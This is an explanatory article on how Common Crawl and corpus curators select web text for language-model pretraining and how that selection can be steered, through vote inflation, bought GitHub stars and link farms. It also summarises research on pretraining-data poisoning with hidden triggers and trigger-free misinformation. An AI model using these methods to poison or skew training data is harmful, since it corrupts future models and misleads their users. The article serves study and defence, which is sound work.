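# How web content is selected for language-model pretraining, and how that selection can be gamed

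## How does a web page end up in a training corpus, and what does it mean to steer that?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of its training, by processing trillions of tokens and adjusting its internal numbers to predict each one from those before it. Later stages, collectively called fine-tuning, train it to follow instructions. The text used in pretraining is called the pretraining corpus, and it is far too large for anyone to read beforehand.

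Most of that text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has published free archives of web pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some version of Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Most developers still include an open web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl at least in part, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). But nobody outside the big companies knows their current mixtures. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, the description of an open three-trillion-token corpus, pointed out that the makers of proprietary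 models often withhold even the size of the corpus. What follows therefore relies mainly on the few developers who publish their methods.

Hardly any developers train on the archive as it stands. A raw crawl is full of navigation menus, error messages, spam, pornography and repeated copies of the same page. Every training token also costs money, so a developer who can afford only part of the web has good reason to choose the better part. Soldaini and colleagues cut about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) estimates that DCLM-Baseline, another open corpus, keeps roughly 1% of Common Crawl.

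### From publication to the crawl

Suppose a retired engineer posts an essay on her small website, arguing that the old dam above her town should come down. The essay can't enter a training corpus until a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, has its address.

Common Crawl keeps the addresses it knows in a database called CrawlDB, which held about 25 billion of them in August 2023. According to Baack, new addresses come from earlier crawls, from smaller crawls run only to find them, and from sitemaps, the files in which a site lists its own pages. So somebody has to link to the essay, or the engineer's site has to list it in a sitemap the crawler reads.

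Each crawl has a size limit, so the crawler may know a page's address without fetching the page. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl took in 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, and that 479 million of the addresses were new. To choose pages, the software ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to all other sites in the web of links (the sum of one over each distance). A high score gets a domain into the crawl and raises the number of pages the crawler takes from it. Addresses that the crawler has not fetched for a while get extra points. The software then raises or lowers the score a domain needs until the crawl is full. A personal site with two incoming links ranks low, so the crawler may well take its front page but not its essays.

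Some sites use a file that tells crawlers to stay away, as the New York Times and Facebook were doing when Baack wrote. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July post that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so a single month's archive understates how much of a site the organisation has collected over the years.

### From the crawl to the corpus

After the crawl, the model's developer takes over from Common Crawl and curates the pages for training. First, a program extracts plain text from each page's code and discards menus and other text outside the main content. This step is crude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, wrote its own extraction software because the usual tools corrupt or drop mathematics and program code. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned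 through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that text in ads placed by ad networks does not appear in the extracted version. If the engineer put her main argument in an image of a chart, it will not reach the model.

The next step is to filter pages by rules. In *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of fully open models, the Allen Institute for AI describes dropping pages that were on a blocklist of addresses, were very short or very long, were heavy with symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. These rules all concern form, so they can remove a sound page, such as an essay full of flow tables. Reflection AI tested a popular set of such rules, at their usual settings, on the technical web text in its final mixture and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens.

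Then the developer removes duplicates. For Olmo 3, this meant deleting exact copies, then near-copies (keeping the one crawled last), then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (keeping at least one occurrence of each). Pasting the essay unchanged onto fifty sites should therefore leave about one copy of it in the pool.

After that, a small model called a quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles text the developer has picked as good. The score is a proxy for quality and rarely involves checking facts. There are exceptions. For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes rating every web document for factual accuracy, grammar, coherence and several other things. Soldaini and colleagues disliked the word "quality" and noted that such filters select by "inherently ideological" criteria.

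The last step is weighting, which determines how often the model sees the remaining text. The Allen Institute sorted its pool into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, shifted the balance towards science and software, and repeated the best-scoring text. One example weighting it gives discards the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

The document counts for Olmo 3's web text run as follows.

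| After this stage | Documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl, 104 archives to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Final mixture | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last figure understates the engineer's chances, because many of the 252.6 billion documents are the same page fetched again in another month. A distinct text that has passed the rules and the removal of copies has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the final mixture. Reflection AI's November 2026 pipeline removes exact copies first and still ends with a similar result, shrinking the English part of its web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion.

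It is unclear whether developers will keep filtering this heavily. Mohri and colleagues trained models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. The small models did better on filtered text, but the larger ones, given enough training steps, did best on the unfiltered sample. The researchers extrapolated that the whole 240-trillion-token pool could become the better choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training. This is a long extrapolation, since their own samples had at most 10 billion tokens. If the estimate is right, quality scores will matter less over time, and competition for a place in the crawl will matter more.

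### What steering is

Suppose the engineer's friends want her essay to get into the corpus. They can turn its tables into prose, post it on a forum where readers vote, ask a river conservation group to link to it, or persuade a well-known magazine to republish it. None of this changes the facts in the essay. From here on, steering means deliberately changing the signals used to select pages, so that chosen genuine content enters the corpus more often than it otherwise would. The actor may be one person or a coordinated actor, meaning a firm, state or group that runs many accounts and sites towards one aim.

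Steering a corpus can also mean planting false text in it. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who uses automated posting to add text to the comment sections of other people's pages, either to make future models repeat certain claims or to make the models worse. The section on coordinated content covers how much of this text survives curation. Some planted text carries a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off bad behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to do this, whatever the size of the model. Planted text can also do harm without a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents that had no trigger, and the models' factual answers changed.

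Every page used in steering could pass a fact-check, but true statements can still mislead in combination, which researchers on human communication call paltering. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news into feeds that hinted at rumours the fragments did not establish. Twelve of the fourteen models they tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The models read these feeds after training, so that rate can't be assumed to apply to pretraining. The concept still applies, because a corpus can be lopsided as a whole even if every page is accurate.

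### Why selection alone matters

Suppose the web has 10,000 pages on whether to remove old dams, and 1,000 of them favour removal. If curation keeps 10% of the pages regardless of their view, the corpus gets 100 pages that favour removal and 900 others. Pages favouring removal still make up 10% of the total.

Supporters of removal now revise their pages without changing any claims, and the keep rate of those pages, the fraction that survives, rises to 30%. The keep rate of the other pages stays at 10%. The corpus then gets 300 pages for removal and 900 others, so the share for removal is 25%, although nobody wrote a new page or took down an opposing one.

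The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of pages for a view set against the number of all the others:

odds after selection = odds before selection × (keep rate of the favoured pages ÷ keep rate of the rest)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio of keep rates is 3, so the odds end at 3 to 9. Only the ratio matters, so cutting the rival pages' keep rate to a third would shift the share by the same amount. A given ratio multiplies a small view's share by more than a large one's. A ratio of 3 raises a view from 1% to about 2.9%, and from 50% to 75%.

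Small advantages at separate stages multiply. Pages that are one and a half times as likely to reach the crawl, and then twice as likely to pass curation, end up with the full factor of three. Repetition works in the same way, since a page that the model sees three times counts as three pages of text. (All this assumes pages of equal length. With unequal ones the sum runs over tokens.)

Writing more pages also raises a view's share of the pages kept. A second thousand pages in favour of removal, at the ordinary 10% keep rate, would bring the view to 200 pages out of 1,100, or 18%. The pages would have to differ from one another, because deduplication removes copies.

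The threefold ratio is invented for illustration. What ratios people can achieve, and whether a model's answers change in proportion to the share of text, are separate questions, each with its own evidence.

### Thresholds and quotas

A developer can select pages with a threshold, which keeps every page that reaches a fixed score, or a quota, which keeps a fixed top fraction by score. The Allen Institute used a threshold for mathematical web pages, keeping all that scored at least 3 out of 4. DCLM-Baseline is an example of a quota. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), it is the top 10% by classifier score of a pool that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

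In the dam example, a threshold lets the corpus grow from 1,000 pages on the subject to 1,200, and all 900 rival pages stay in. A quota of 1,000 pages forces 200 out, and the result depends on how high the promoted pages score. If they barely clear the old cutoff, they are the lowest-scoring pages and drop out again, so the promoting side's share falls back to 10%. If they score near the top, 200 rival pages drop out instead, and the share reaches 30%. Under a quota, a page has to outscore other pages rather than just reach a fixed score, so if every side promotes its pages equally well, the cutoff rises and no side's share changes.

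In practice, quotas seldom cover a single dispute. In Olmo 3, the tiers are set within each of 24 broad topics, so the engineer's essay competes with everything else in, for instance, politics. The pages it displaces will mostly be about something other than dams, so the people who lose out mostly have no stake in the dam debate. Within that debate, the share ends up near the threshold result of 25%.

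A threshold and a quota can be hard to tell apart in practice. Reflection AI describes a threshold on the quality score of its English web text, but it set that threshold by keeping the top nine of twenty equal tiers, or 45% of the tokens, so it is in effect a quota. The crawl also works like a quota, because the score a domain needs shifts until the crawl is full.

### Who would want to

Marketers already try to steer this selection. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), written for Common Crawl, describes search-engine optimisation (SEO) consultants who now look up their clients' harmonic centrality. These consultants work to raise sites in search results, and one of them has built a free tool that covers about 18 million domains. Burns reasons that a higher rank brings more frequent crawling, which brings more appearances in the archives and so a greater presence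 in training data. The last step is less certain, because curation reduces repeated captures of an unchanged page to one. A higher rank should still help by getting more of a site's distinct pages fetched.

States with a message to spread abroad have an interest in steering the corpus, as do advocacy groups on either side of a question like the dam and any author who wants a future model to know their argument. Most of what they would do is ordinary. Publishers send out review copies, scholars post free versions of their papers, and charities ask for links. The corpus isn't neutral without steering either, since filters throw out good technical pages for having too many symbols. An engineer who rewrites her tables as prose may only be correcting that mistake, while a ministry that runs four hundred sites to make the true stories it prefers more common in the corpus is doing something different.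 Drawing the line between the two requires an argument about what curators and readers are owed.

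## Do votes and shared links decide what is included, and can they be inflated?

Some curators rely partly on readers to select content. On Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, people post links or text, and others vote posts and comments up or down. The score, also called karma, is upvotes minus downvotes. Curators can collect these scores at almost no cost, and the voters have presumably looked at the page.

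OpenAI used Reddit votes to select the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that their first experiments with Common Crawl ran into a lot of unintelligible text, and that filtering a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much. So they fetched the pages behind the 45 million outbound Reddit links that had at least 3 karma. After they removed duplicates, Wikipedia and some other material, slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, says the rule produced better data than Common Crawl. But by OpenAI's own account, 3 karma indicates only that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

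OpenAI kept WebText private, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt it as OpenWebText, which has 8,013,769 documents according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. OpenWebText2 covers Reddit posts up to April 2020 and has 17.1 million documents, each with a combined score of 3 or more.

### Votes on comments and stars on code

WebText used votes on Reddit posts to select linked pages, while Soldaini and colleagues used votes to select text written on Reddit itself for Dolma. They started from 378 million posts and comments from 2005 to March 2023 and dropped every comment with a score below 3. Citing earlier research, they argued that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and those that lead to emotionally charged exchanges. They also cited WebText as a precedent. But a comment's depth in a thread has no bearing on whether it is right, and a careful reply far down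 the page may score below 3 because few people scrolled to it.

Dolma's other rules for Reddit removed comments under 500 characters, posts under 400, and anything over 40,000. They also removed anything deleted by its author or a moderator, anything its author had marked as adult, and everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had a lot of adult material. The remaining text was about 80 billion tokens, under 3% of Dolma.

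Soldaini and colleagues also tested whether to keep threads together, and their models did better when every comment was a separate document. A comment with a false claim and 3 votes therefore enters the corpus separately from any reply that corrected it, and the reply is included only if it also reaches 3 votes.

Curators of code can use GitHub stars as a similar signal. GitHub is a site where programmers publish projects, called repositories, and users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. In *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on a code-writing model with 1.1 billion parameters, filtering by stars made the model worse at writing code, while removing near-copies made it slightly better. The star filter also removed over 60% of the data, so the model may have done worse partly because it had less to train on. Soldaini and colleagues got a better result with a set of rules that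 dropped repositories with few or no stars and files with too many or too few comments. They tested the rules only as a set, so the star rule may not have contributed to the gain. Curators have also used the scores on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to choose among answers.

Most developers publish little about their data, so it is hard to tell how many corpora from 2025 and 2026 still use vote counts directly. The Allen Institute, for Olmo 3, and Reflection AI both describe selecting web text with rules and classifier scores rather than the votes used for WebText. One likely reason is that vote-filtered links yield too little text. Fifteen years of Reddit links gave OpenWebText2 17 million documents, while Olmo 3's final web mixture has 3.15 billion. Another is availability, since Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* lists its hosted copy as defunct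 because the source data are no longer available. Votes probably have more influence now through quality classifiers, some of which were trained on upvoted answers as examples of good text.

### What a score of 3 amounts to

Suppose one of the engineer's friends posts a link to her essay about the dam in a subreddit on rivers. Reddit starts the post at 1, counting the poster's own vote, so two more upvotes bring it to 3 if nobody votes it down. Under the WebText rule, three people, such as an author and two friends, could therefore put a page on the list.

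*Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) gives a rough idea of how low a score of 3 is. It compared the scores of Reddit posts that contained memes. The median score in each group of posts was between 3 and 5, while the averages ran from about 95 to 225. Posts with memes aren't a fair sample of posts with links to articles, but if links do about as well, at least half of them reach 3 without inflated votes.

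That limits what extra votes can achieve. If half of the posted links pass anyway, getting all of a group's links over the mark only doubles the group's keep rate, which is a ratio of 2 in the earlier formula for odds. Posting the link matters much more, because a page that nobody posts has a keep rate of zero. The engineer's friends would have helped her essay get into WebText mostly by sharing it, and the same is true for anyone promoting a hundred pages.

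Downvotes can also keep comments out. One more downvote would have excluded a Dolma comment with a score of exactly 3. Someone who wanted arguments for dam removal to make up more of the corpus could therefore downvote opposing comments instead of upvoting supportive ones.

A ranking would be much harder to influence than a fixed minimum score. Suppose a curator sorted 1,000 links about rivers by score and kept the top hundred. Reddit scores are so uneven that the hundredth link might have several hundred points, and two friends' votes would make no difference. The cutoff would also rise once supporters of the dam began collecting votes. With a fixed minimum, a hundred new posts need 200 extra votes in total, and the same two accounts could cast them all. With a ranking, each post might need hundreds of votes, and the promoted posts would compete with one another.

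One advantage of the low threshold is that it limits what a well-funded campaign can gain by buying votes, because WebText includes a page with 30,000 votes only once, the same as a page with 3.

### What a planted vote does

An early vote can also attract others. In a randomised experiment published in 2013 by Muchnik and colleagues, a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026).

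*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. The researchers randomly gave posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely than those left alone to finish with a score of at least 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These increases are relative, and few posts score that high. Downvotes generally made high scores less likely but had no effect on the chance of reaching the very highest scores.

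*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that Reddit's default ranking shows posts with more and quicker votes to more people, who then add their own votes. It also cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read. So a few early voters can decide what a much larger audience sees. A user can also help a post by voting down the ones around it.

If a curator sets a threshold of 3 points, a planted vote therefore supplies one of the two points a new post still needs and makes a genuine vote for the other more likely. The measured effects on scores of 1,000 and above would matter more to a curator who ranked posts by score.

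### The market in stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found merchants selling GitHub stars for $0.10 to $2 each, often in orders of at least 50. Fifty stars would thus cost between $5 and $100, and fifty is more than "few" under almost any reading of a rule like Dolma's.

To measure the trade, the researchers searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars. Their program, StarScout, looks for accounts that star a single repository, do at most one other thing there that day, and are never active again. It also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts that star ten or more of the same repositories within 30-day windows.

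StarScout flagged about 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub, up from 4.5 million in the study's first version, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*. Popular repositories receive some fake stars they didn't ask for, probably to make the accounts giving them look normal. The study therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if it received more than 50 fake stars in some month, these made up most of its stars that month, and fake stars were over 10% of its total. That left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars were running such campaigns.

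Nobody can see directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues checked StarScout's results indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The deletions are weaker evidence of fake stars than they seem, because GitHub may have removed many of the repositories for spreading malware rather than for buying stars. Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

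People also buy stars for genuine projects. Among flagged repositories that were still online, the researchers classed about 23% as spam or phishing and 17% as AI projects, many of which were code for academic papers or start-up products. These AI projects are the closest cases here to steering with truthful content, since the promoted material may be what it appears to be.

The purchases raised the count much more reliably than they raised interest. In a statistical model of monthly star counts, a 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% rise in real stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month. From the third month on, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. The researchers caution that this may not be cause and effect, because an inexperienced owner might both buy stars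 and attract few users. Still, the result suggests that the boost from a planted Reddit vote doesn't carry over to stars bought by the hundred. A data filter that uses only the total would still count the bought stars.

GitHub's ranking was less affected by manipulation than its raw counts. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub Trending, the page that lists fast-rising projects. The true number is probably higher, because the archive the researchers used covers just five programming languages. Many malware repositories may also have disappeared before they could rise. Even so, the low number is consistent with the argument that a ranking is harder to game than a fixed threshold.

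### What platforms do about it

GitHub forbids bought, exchanged and rewarded stars, but it removes them unevenly. Almost all of the 149 suspected fake stars in one repository that He and colleagues examined were gone, while in another, 175 of 197 were still there a year later. The researchers recommend giving more weight to stars from established users or from developers who use the software, and quietly ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. They also cite earlier work on Facebook, where sellers of fake likes escaped detection by imitating the activity of ordinary users.

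These defences suit large campaigns, since fifty accounts that repeatedly act together leave a clear trace, while two votes on a Reddit post leave almost none. Friends who share an article look the same in the data as a campaign that has recruited two helpers, so no platform could prevent manipulation of a score threshold of 3 without also penalising ordinary users. A curator could make manipulation easier to police by choosing a signal that takes many independent people to move.

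Moderators are probably more lenient with truthful content than with the repositories in this study. Detectors like StarScout use account behaviour, not repository contents, so in principle they catch an honest project as readily as a fraudulent one. But He and colleagues suspect that GitHub prioritises malware, and moderators have less reason to hurry to delete a useful program with bought stars.

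### What the votes measure

Even honest votes track accuracy poorly. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained a small model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which ones would score well compared with the comment they answered, then used its predictions as the reward to train six language models further. All six got better at recognising humour, by three percentage points at most, and all became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell even in the versions that saw no Reddit text during this training, so Scott and Roberts attribute the drop to the reward itself. The experiment adjusted finished models, and choosing pretraining text by votes might have a weaker effect or none. Still, the result gives curators a reason to doubt that a vote filter favours accurate pages.

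Votes mean even less when programs cast them. On Moltbook, a social network launched in 2026, every participant is an AI agent, a language model that runs on its owner's computer and acts without step-by-step direction. The site has posts, comments and votes like Reddit's. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Of the comments, 97.3% had no upvotes, so at most 2.7% could have passed Dolma's threshold of 3. A post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (0.063, where 1 is a perfect correlation) or with whether it included a link. They had a moderate correlation with its number of comments (0.317), which the researchers attribute to posts near the top of the feed getting more of both.

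Length and links are crude measures of quality, so these figures alone don't prove that the votes were a poor guide to it. But the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which is further evidence that they were.

Much of the agents' behaviour comes from a shared file of instructions, which each agent downloads from the site every 30 minutes. Around the start of March, Moltbook's operators rewrote the file to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed, and to upvote whatever they enjoyed. Daily posts fell by 48%, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues take the rise in upvotes as a sign that agents vote when voting is an explicit step. The evidence is thin, because it covers four days and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly over the same period.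 The fall in posting is stronger evidence of the file's influence, and it suggests that whoever writes the file may be able to direct votes too, without buying accounts.

### From a vote count to a corpus

None of these experiments followed an inflated vote or star into a training corpus, so we can only infer that inflated counts affect what is included. The inference is direct for a corpus built like WebText or Dolma's Reddit text, because the curator compares the recorded score with a threshold, and a fake vote raises that score as much as a real one. The copied data keep the score from the day they were copied, even if the platform later removes the fake votes.

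Timing also protected some corpora. The code in Dolma comes from a collection made in March 2023, before the 2024 wave of fake stars. A later copy would also have missed much of the promoted code, since 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. A group promoting genuine work wouldn't have that problem, because it has no reason to take the work down.

For web corpora that no longer use votes, a high score can help only indirectly. If the engineer's essay does well on the rivers subreddit, people who see it there may link to it from their own sites, and those links affect whether Common Crawl fetches the page.

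## How do links decide which sites are crawled, and can a site's rank be raised?

A link to the engineer's essay can help Common Crawl's crawler find it and also raise the rank of her site. Anyone can make links, so it matters how much a given set of them can raise a site's rank.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Most of the public detail comes from Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl. In his lecture slides, *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023) explained that the crawler has to choose which pages to fetch because a monthly crawl captured about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses.

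Common Crawl does some of its selection when it adds addresses to the database. Before each crawl, it added roughly 4 billion addresses sampled from links in the previous crawl, another 4 billion sampled from 20 million sitemaps, and 1.5 billion from a one-day side crawl that started at 40 million home pages. The sampling is partly random and partly based on ranking signals. Common Crawl always looks for new addresses in the sitemaps or home pages of top-ranked domains, but only sometimes in those of lower-ranked ones. The engineer could therefore list every essay in her sitemap and still have the crawler miss them that month.

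In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Nagel explained that the crawler doesn't choose addresses from its database at random at this stage. The software gives each address a "generator score", starting with the page's own score, which reflects the rank of its domain and the links to the page. It adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for every day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and a further amount if the page was missing or unchanged at the last fetch. The software leaves out addresses below a threshold, sorts the rest of each domain by score, and takes addresses from the top until the domain reaches its limit.

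Links also have to stay up, because Common Crawl deletes an address from its database if the crawler hasn't come across it for 13 months.

The limits depend on the domain's harmonic centrality rank. A domain such as example.org can contain many hosts, which are full site names like blog.example.org, and there are limits on those too. Nagel gave these figures for 2022:

| Limit | Top-ranked domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or not yet seen |
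|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between the two extremes, the limits fall on a logarithmic scale.

Common Crawl doesn't seem to have published newer limits. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), an October paper from inside the organisation, confirms that harmonic centrality still guides how the crawler divides its effort, but gives no limits. The limits have probably changed, because the crawl now takes fewer pages from each domain. Nagel describes a crawl of 3 billion pages from 35 million domains, about 86 per domain. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, about 65 per domain.

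A limit of 1,000 addresses does not affect the engineer, whose site might have forty pages. Ostendorff found that, for most hosts, the crawler had already fetched nearly every address on record. A small site needs to get its pages into the database and over the threshold.

Limits matter to large sites. If they fall in a straight line on logarithmic scales from the first rank to the 64 millionth (one reading of Nagel's description), the limit could be about 3,000 addresses for the domain ranked 10 millionth and about 11,000 for the one ranked 1 millionth. A ministry with 200,000 accurate press articles on one site could then get nearly four times as many into the crawl by climbing from the lower rank to the higher, which gives a ratio of almost 4 in the earlier formula for odds, before any curation. The climb would take time to have an effect, because Common Crawl computes ranks from the links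 in three monthly crawls and uses them to steer the next three.

### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Common Crawl publishes two scores for every site in its link graph. Harmonic centrality adds up closeness:

H(x) = sum, over every other site y, of 1 ÷ d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

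PageRank instead passes score along links:

PR(x) = (1 − α) ÷ n + α × sum, over every site y that links to x, of PR(y) ÷ L(y)

L(y) is the number of outgoing links from y, n is the number of sites, and α is usually 0.85. The formula describes someone who clicks links at random and occasionally jumps to a random site. A site's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there.

Sources disagree about the direction in which harmonic centrality measures distance. Common Crawl's statistics page describes the distance from a site to the others. If that were literally true, a site could raise its rank by linking to Google and Wikipedia. *BUbiNG* (Boldi, Marino and colleagues, 2016), which describes an open-source crawler, measures distance from the other sites to the site being ranked, as above. Common Crawl almost certainly does the same, because Nagel describes spam domains that rank low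 despite having a great many outgoing links.

The choice of score affects which sites the crawler favours. Nagel listed the 26 .edu domains with the highest harmonic centrality, and all of them ranked higher by that score than by PageRank. Stanford, for example, was 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank.

### A thousand new domains against one good link

Suppose a campaign registers 1,000 domains and links each one directly to the engineer's site. This is a link farm, a group of sites created to raise a target's rank. Each new domain is one step away and adds at most 1 to her site's harmonic centrality, so the farm adds at most 1,000.

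If a national newspaper links to her instead, and 40 million domains can reach the newspaper in three steps, they can all reach her in four. That gives her 40 million × ¼, or 10 million. The newspaper itself gets 40 million × ⅓, about 13.3 million, from the same domains, so one link gives her three-quarters of the newspaper's score. The campaign would need 10 million domains of its own to match that link.

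The 40 million is close to the most that could add to any site's score. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) counts 118.0 million domains. Of these, 74.5 million have no outgoing links on record and so can't add to another site's score, which leaves 43.5 million that can.

Common Crawl sets limits by rank, so a small gain in score might matter if many sites had similar scores. *Harmony in the Australian Domain Space* (Gong, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024) sorted the scores of Australian domains into six clusters and found that the overall pattern hardly changed from 2018 to 2023. One would expect clusters if a site's score depends mostly on how many links separate it from the well-connected middle of the web. But if 5 million domains had scores spread evenly between 9.5 and 10.5 million, an extra 1,000 points would take a site past only 5,000 of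 them, a tiny change on a logarithmic scale that covers 64 million ranks.

A link from a second newspaper as central as the first would add almost nothing to the site's harmonic centrality, because the 40 million domains would still be four steps away. It would raise the site's PageRank about as much as the first link did, though. Once a site has one good link, more links therefore do little for its harmonic centrality, although they can still help the crawler find individual pages.

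PageRank also divides a site's influence among everything it links to. Harmonic centrality doesn't, so the newspaper's link brings the engineer's site just as close to the rest of the web whether the newspaper links to ten other sites or a million. A link that a central site gives to anyone who asks therefore raises a site's rank as much as one that an editor chose carefully. However, the crawler respects "nofollow", a tag that sites can use to ask crawlers not to follow a link, and many sites put it on links that users post.

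A site also passes rank to the sites it links to. If the engineer's site linked to 1,000 others, the 40 million domains would be five steps from each of them, and each would score at least 8 million. So harmonic centrality protects well against many weak sites raising the rank of one target, but much less well against one well-placed site raising the rank of many. This applies to both honest and dishonest networks, because neither formula uses the text of a page.

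### What researchers have measured

Delvenne and Libert (2007), in *Centrality measures and thermodynamic formalism for complex networks*, tested a link farm on PageRank. From 289,000 pages of Stanford's web, they picked one that ranked 154,325th and added 100 pages that linked to one another and to it. The chosen page rose to 29,173rd. The farm works because the first term of the PageRank formula gives every page a small score, however new the page is, and the farm's pages pass their scores on through their links.

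Delvenne and Libert didn't test harmonic centrality, under which the same farm would have added at most 100 points. Their graph was also small, and a farm making up the same proportion of today's domain graph would need about 41,000 domains. Each domain costs money to register, while a new page costs almost nothing.

Boldi and colleagues ranked hosts by number of linking hosts, by PageRank and by harmonic centrality in three crawls of about a billion pages each. The crawls covered British sites, sites in the European Union's national domains, and a shallow sample of the whole web. Spam and service sites took almost all the top ten places by number of linking hosts and most of those by PageRank. For Britain, harmonic centrality put the BBC, the health service and the statistics office in the top ten, but some spam and service sites remained. The site postcodeof.co.uk came first on all three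 British lists, and namefun.co.uk, second by the other two measures, still came sixth by harmonic centrality. In the worldwide sample, the top ten by harmonic centrality included a server that supplies fonts to other people's pages.

The comparison covers only the top ten names and relies on the researchers' judgement of them. Two of the researchers had argued for harmonic centrality in an earlier paper. The spammers were targeting search engines, so harmonic centrality may have seemed free of spam partly because nobody was trying to raise a site's score on it.

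Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence on large numbers of domains in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*. They ranked the domains in two academic crawls, one with 6.3 billion pages, using several methods, and opened the top 1,000 of each ranking in a browser to look for spam. PageRank's top 1,000 included more than 30 spam domains, two of them in the top ten on the larger crawl. Ranking by the number of linking domains included nine on that crawl. The best method, which counted the domains exactly two steps away, included one on the larger crawl and two on the other. The study didn't include harmonic centrality, which counts domains at every distance, but the two-step count is the most similar method it tested.

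One of their cases is unusually close to steering with truthful content. Hundreds of domains connected with worldnews.com looked legitimate and linked to valid news articles, but nearly every one also linked to all the others. These links put many of them at around 4,000th place among 89 million domains under the plain count. The two-step count kept them all out of the top 10,000, because sites that all link directly to one another have no other group member two steps away. Cui and colleagues estimate that a link farm would need millions of domains, rather than thousands, to compete with reputable sites on that measure. Harmonic centrality should also resist such a group, because a few hundred direct links add only a few hundred points.

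All this applies to the top of the ranking, where the limits are largest. Cui and colleagues accepted that spam and obscure honest sites would share a small default allowance, because neither takes much of the crawler's time at that level. This is true of a single site, but a large enough group of low-ranked sites can take up a noticeable part of a crawl.

### The spam cluster of October 2017

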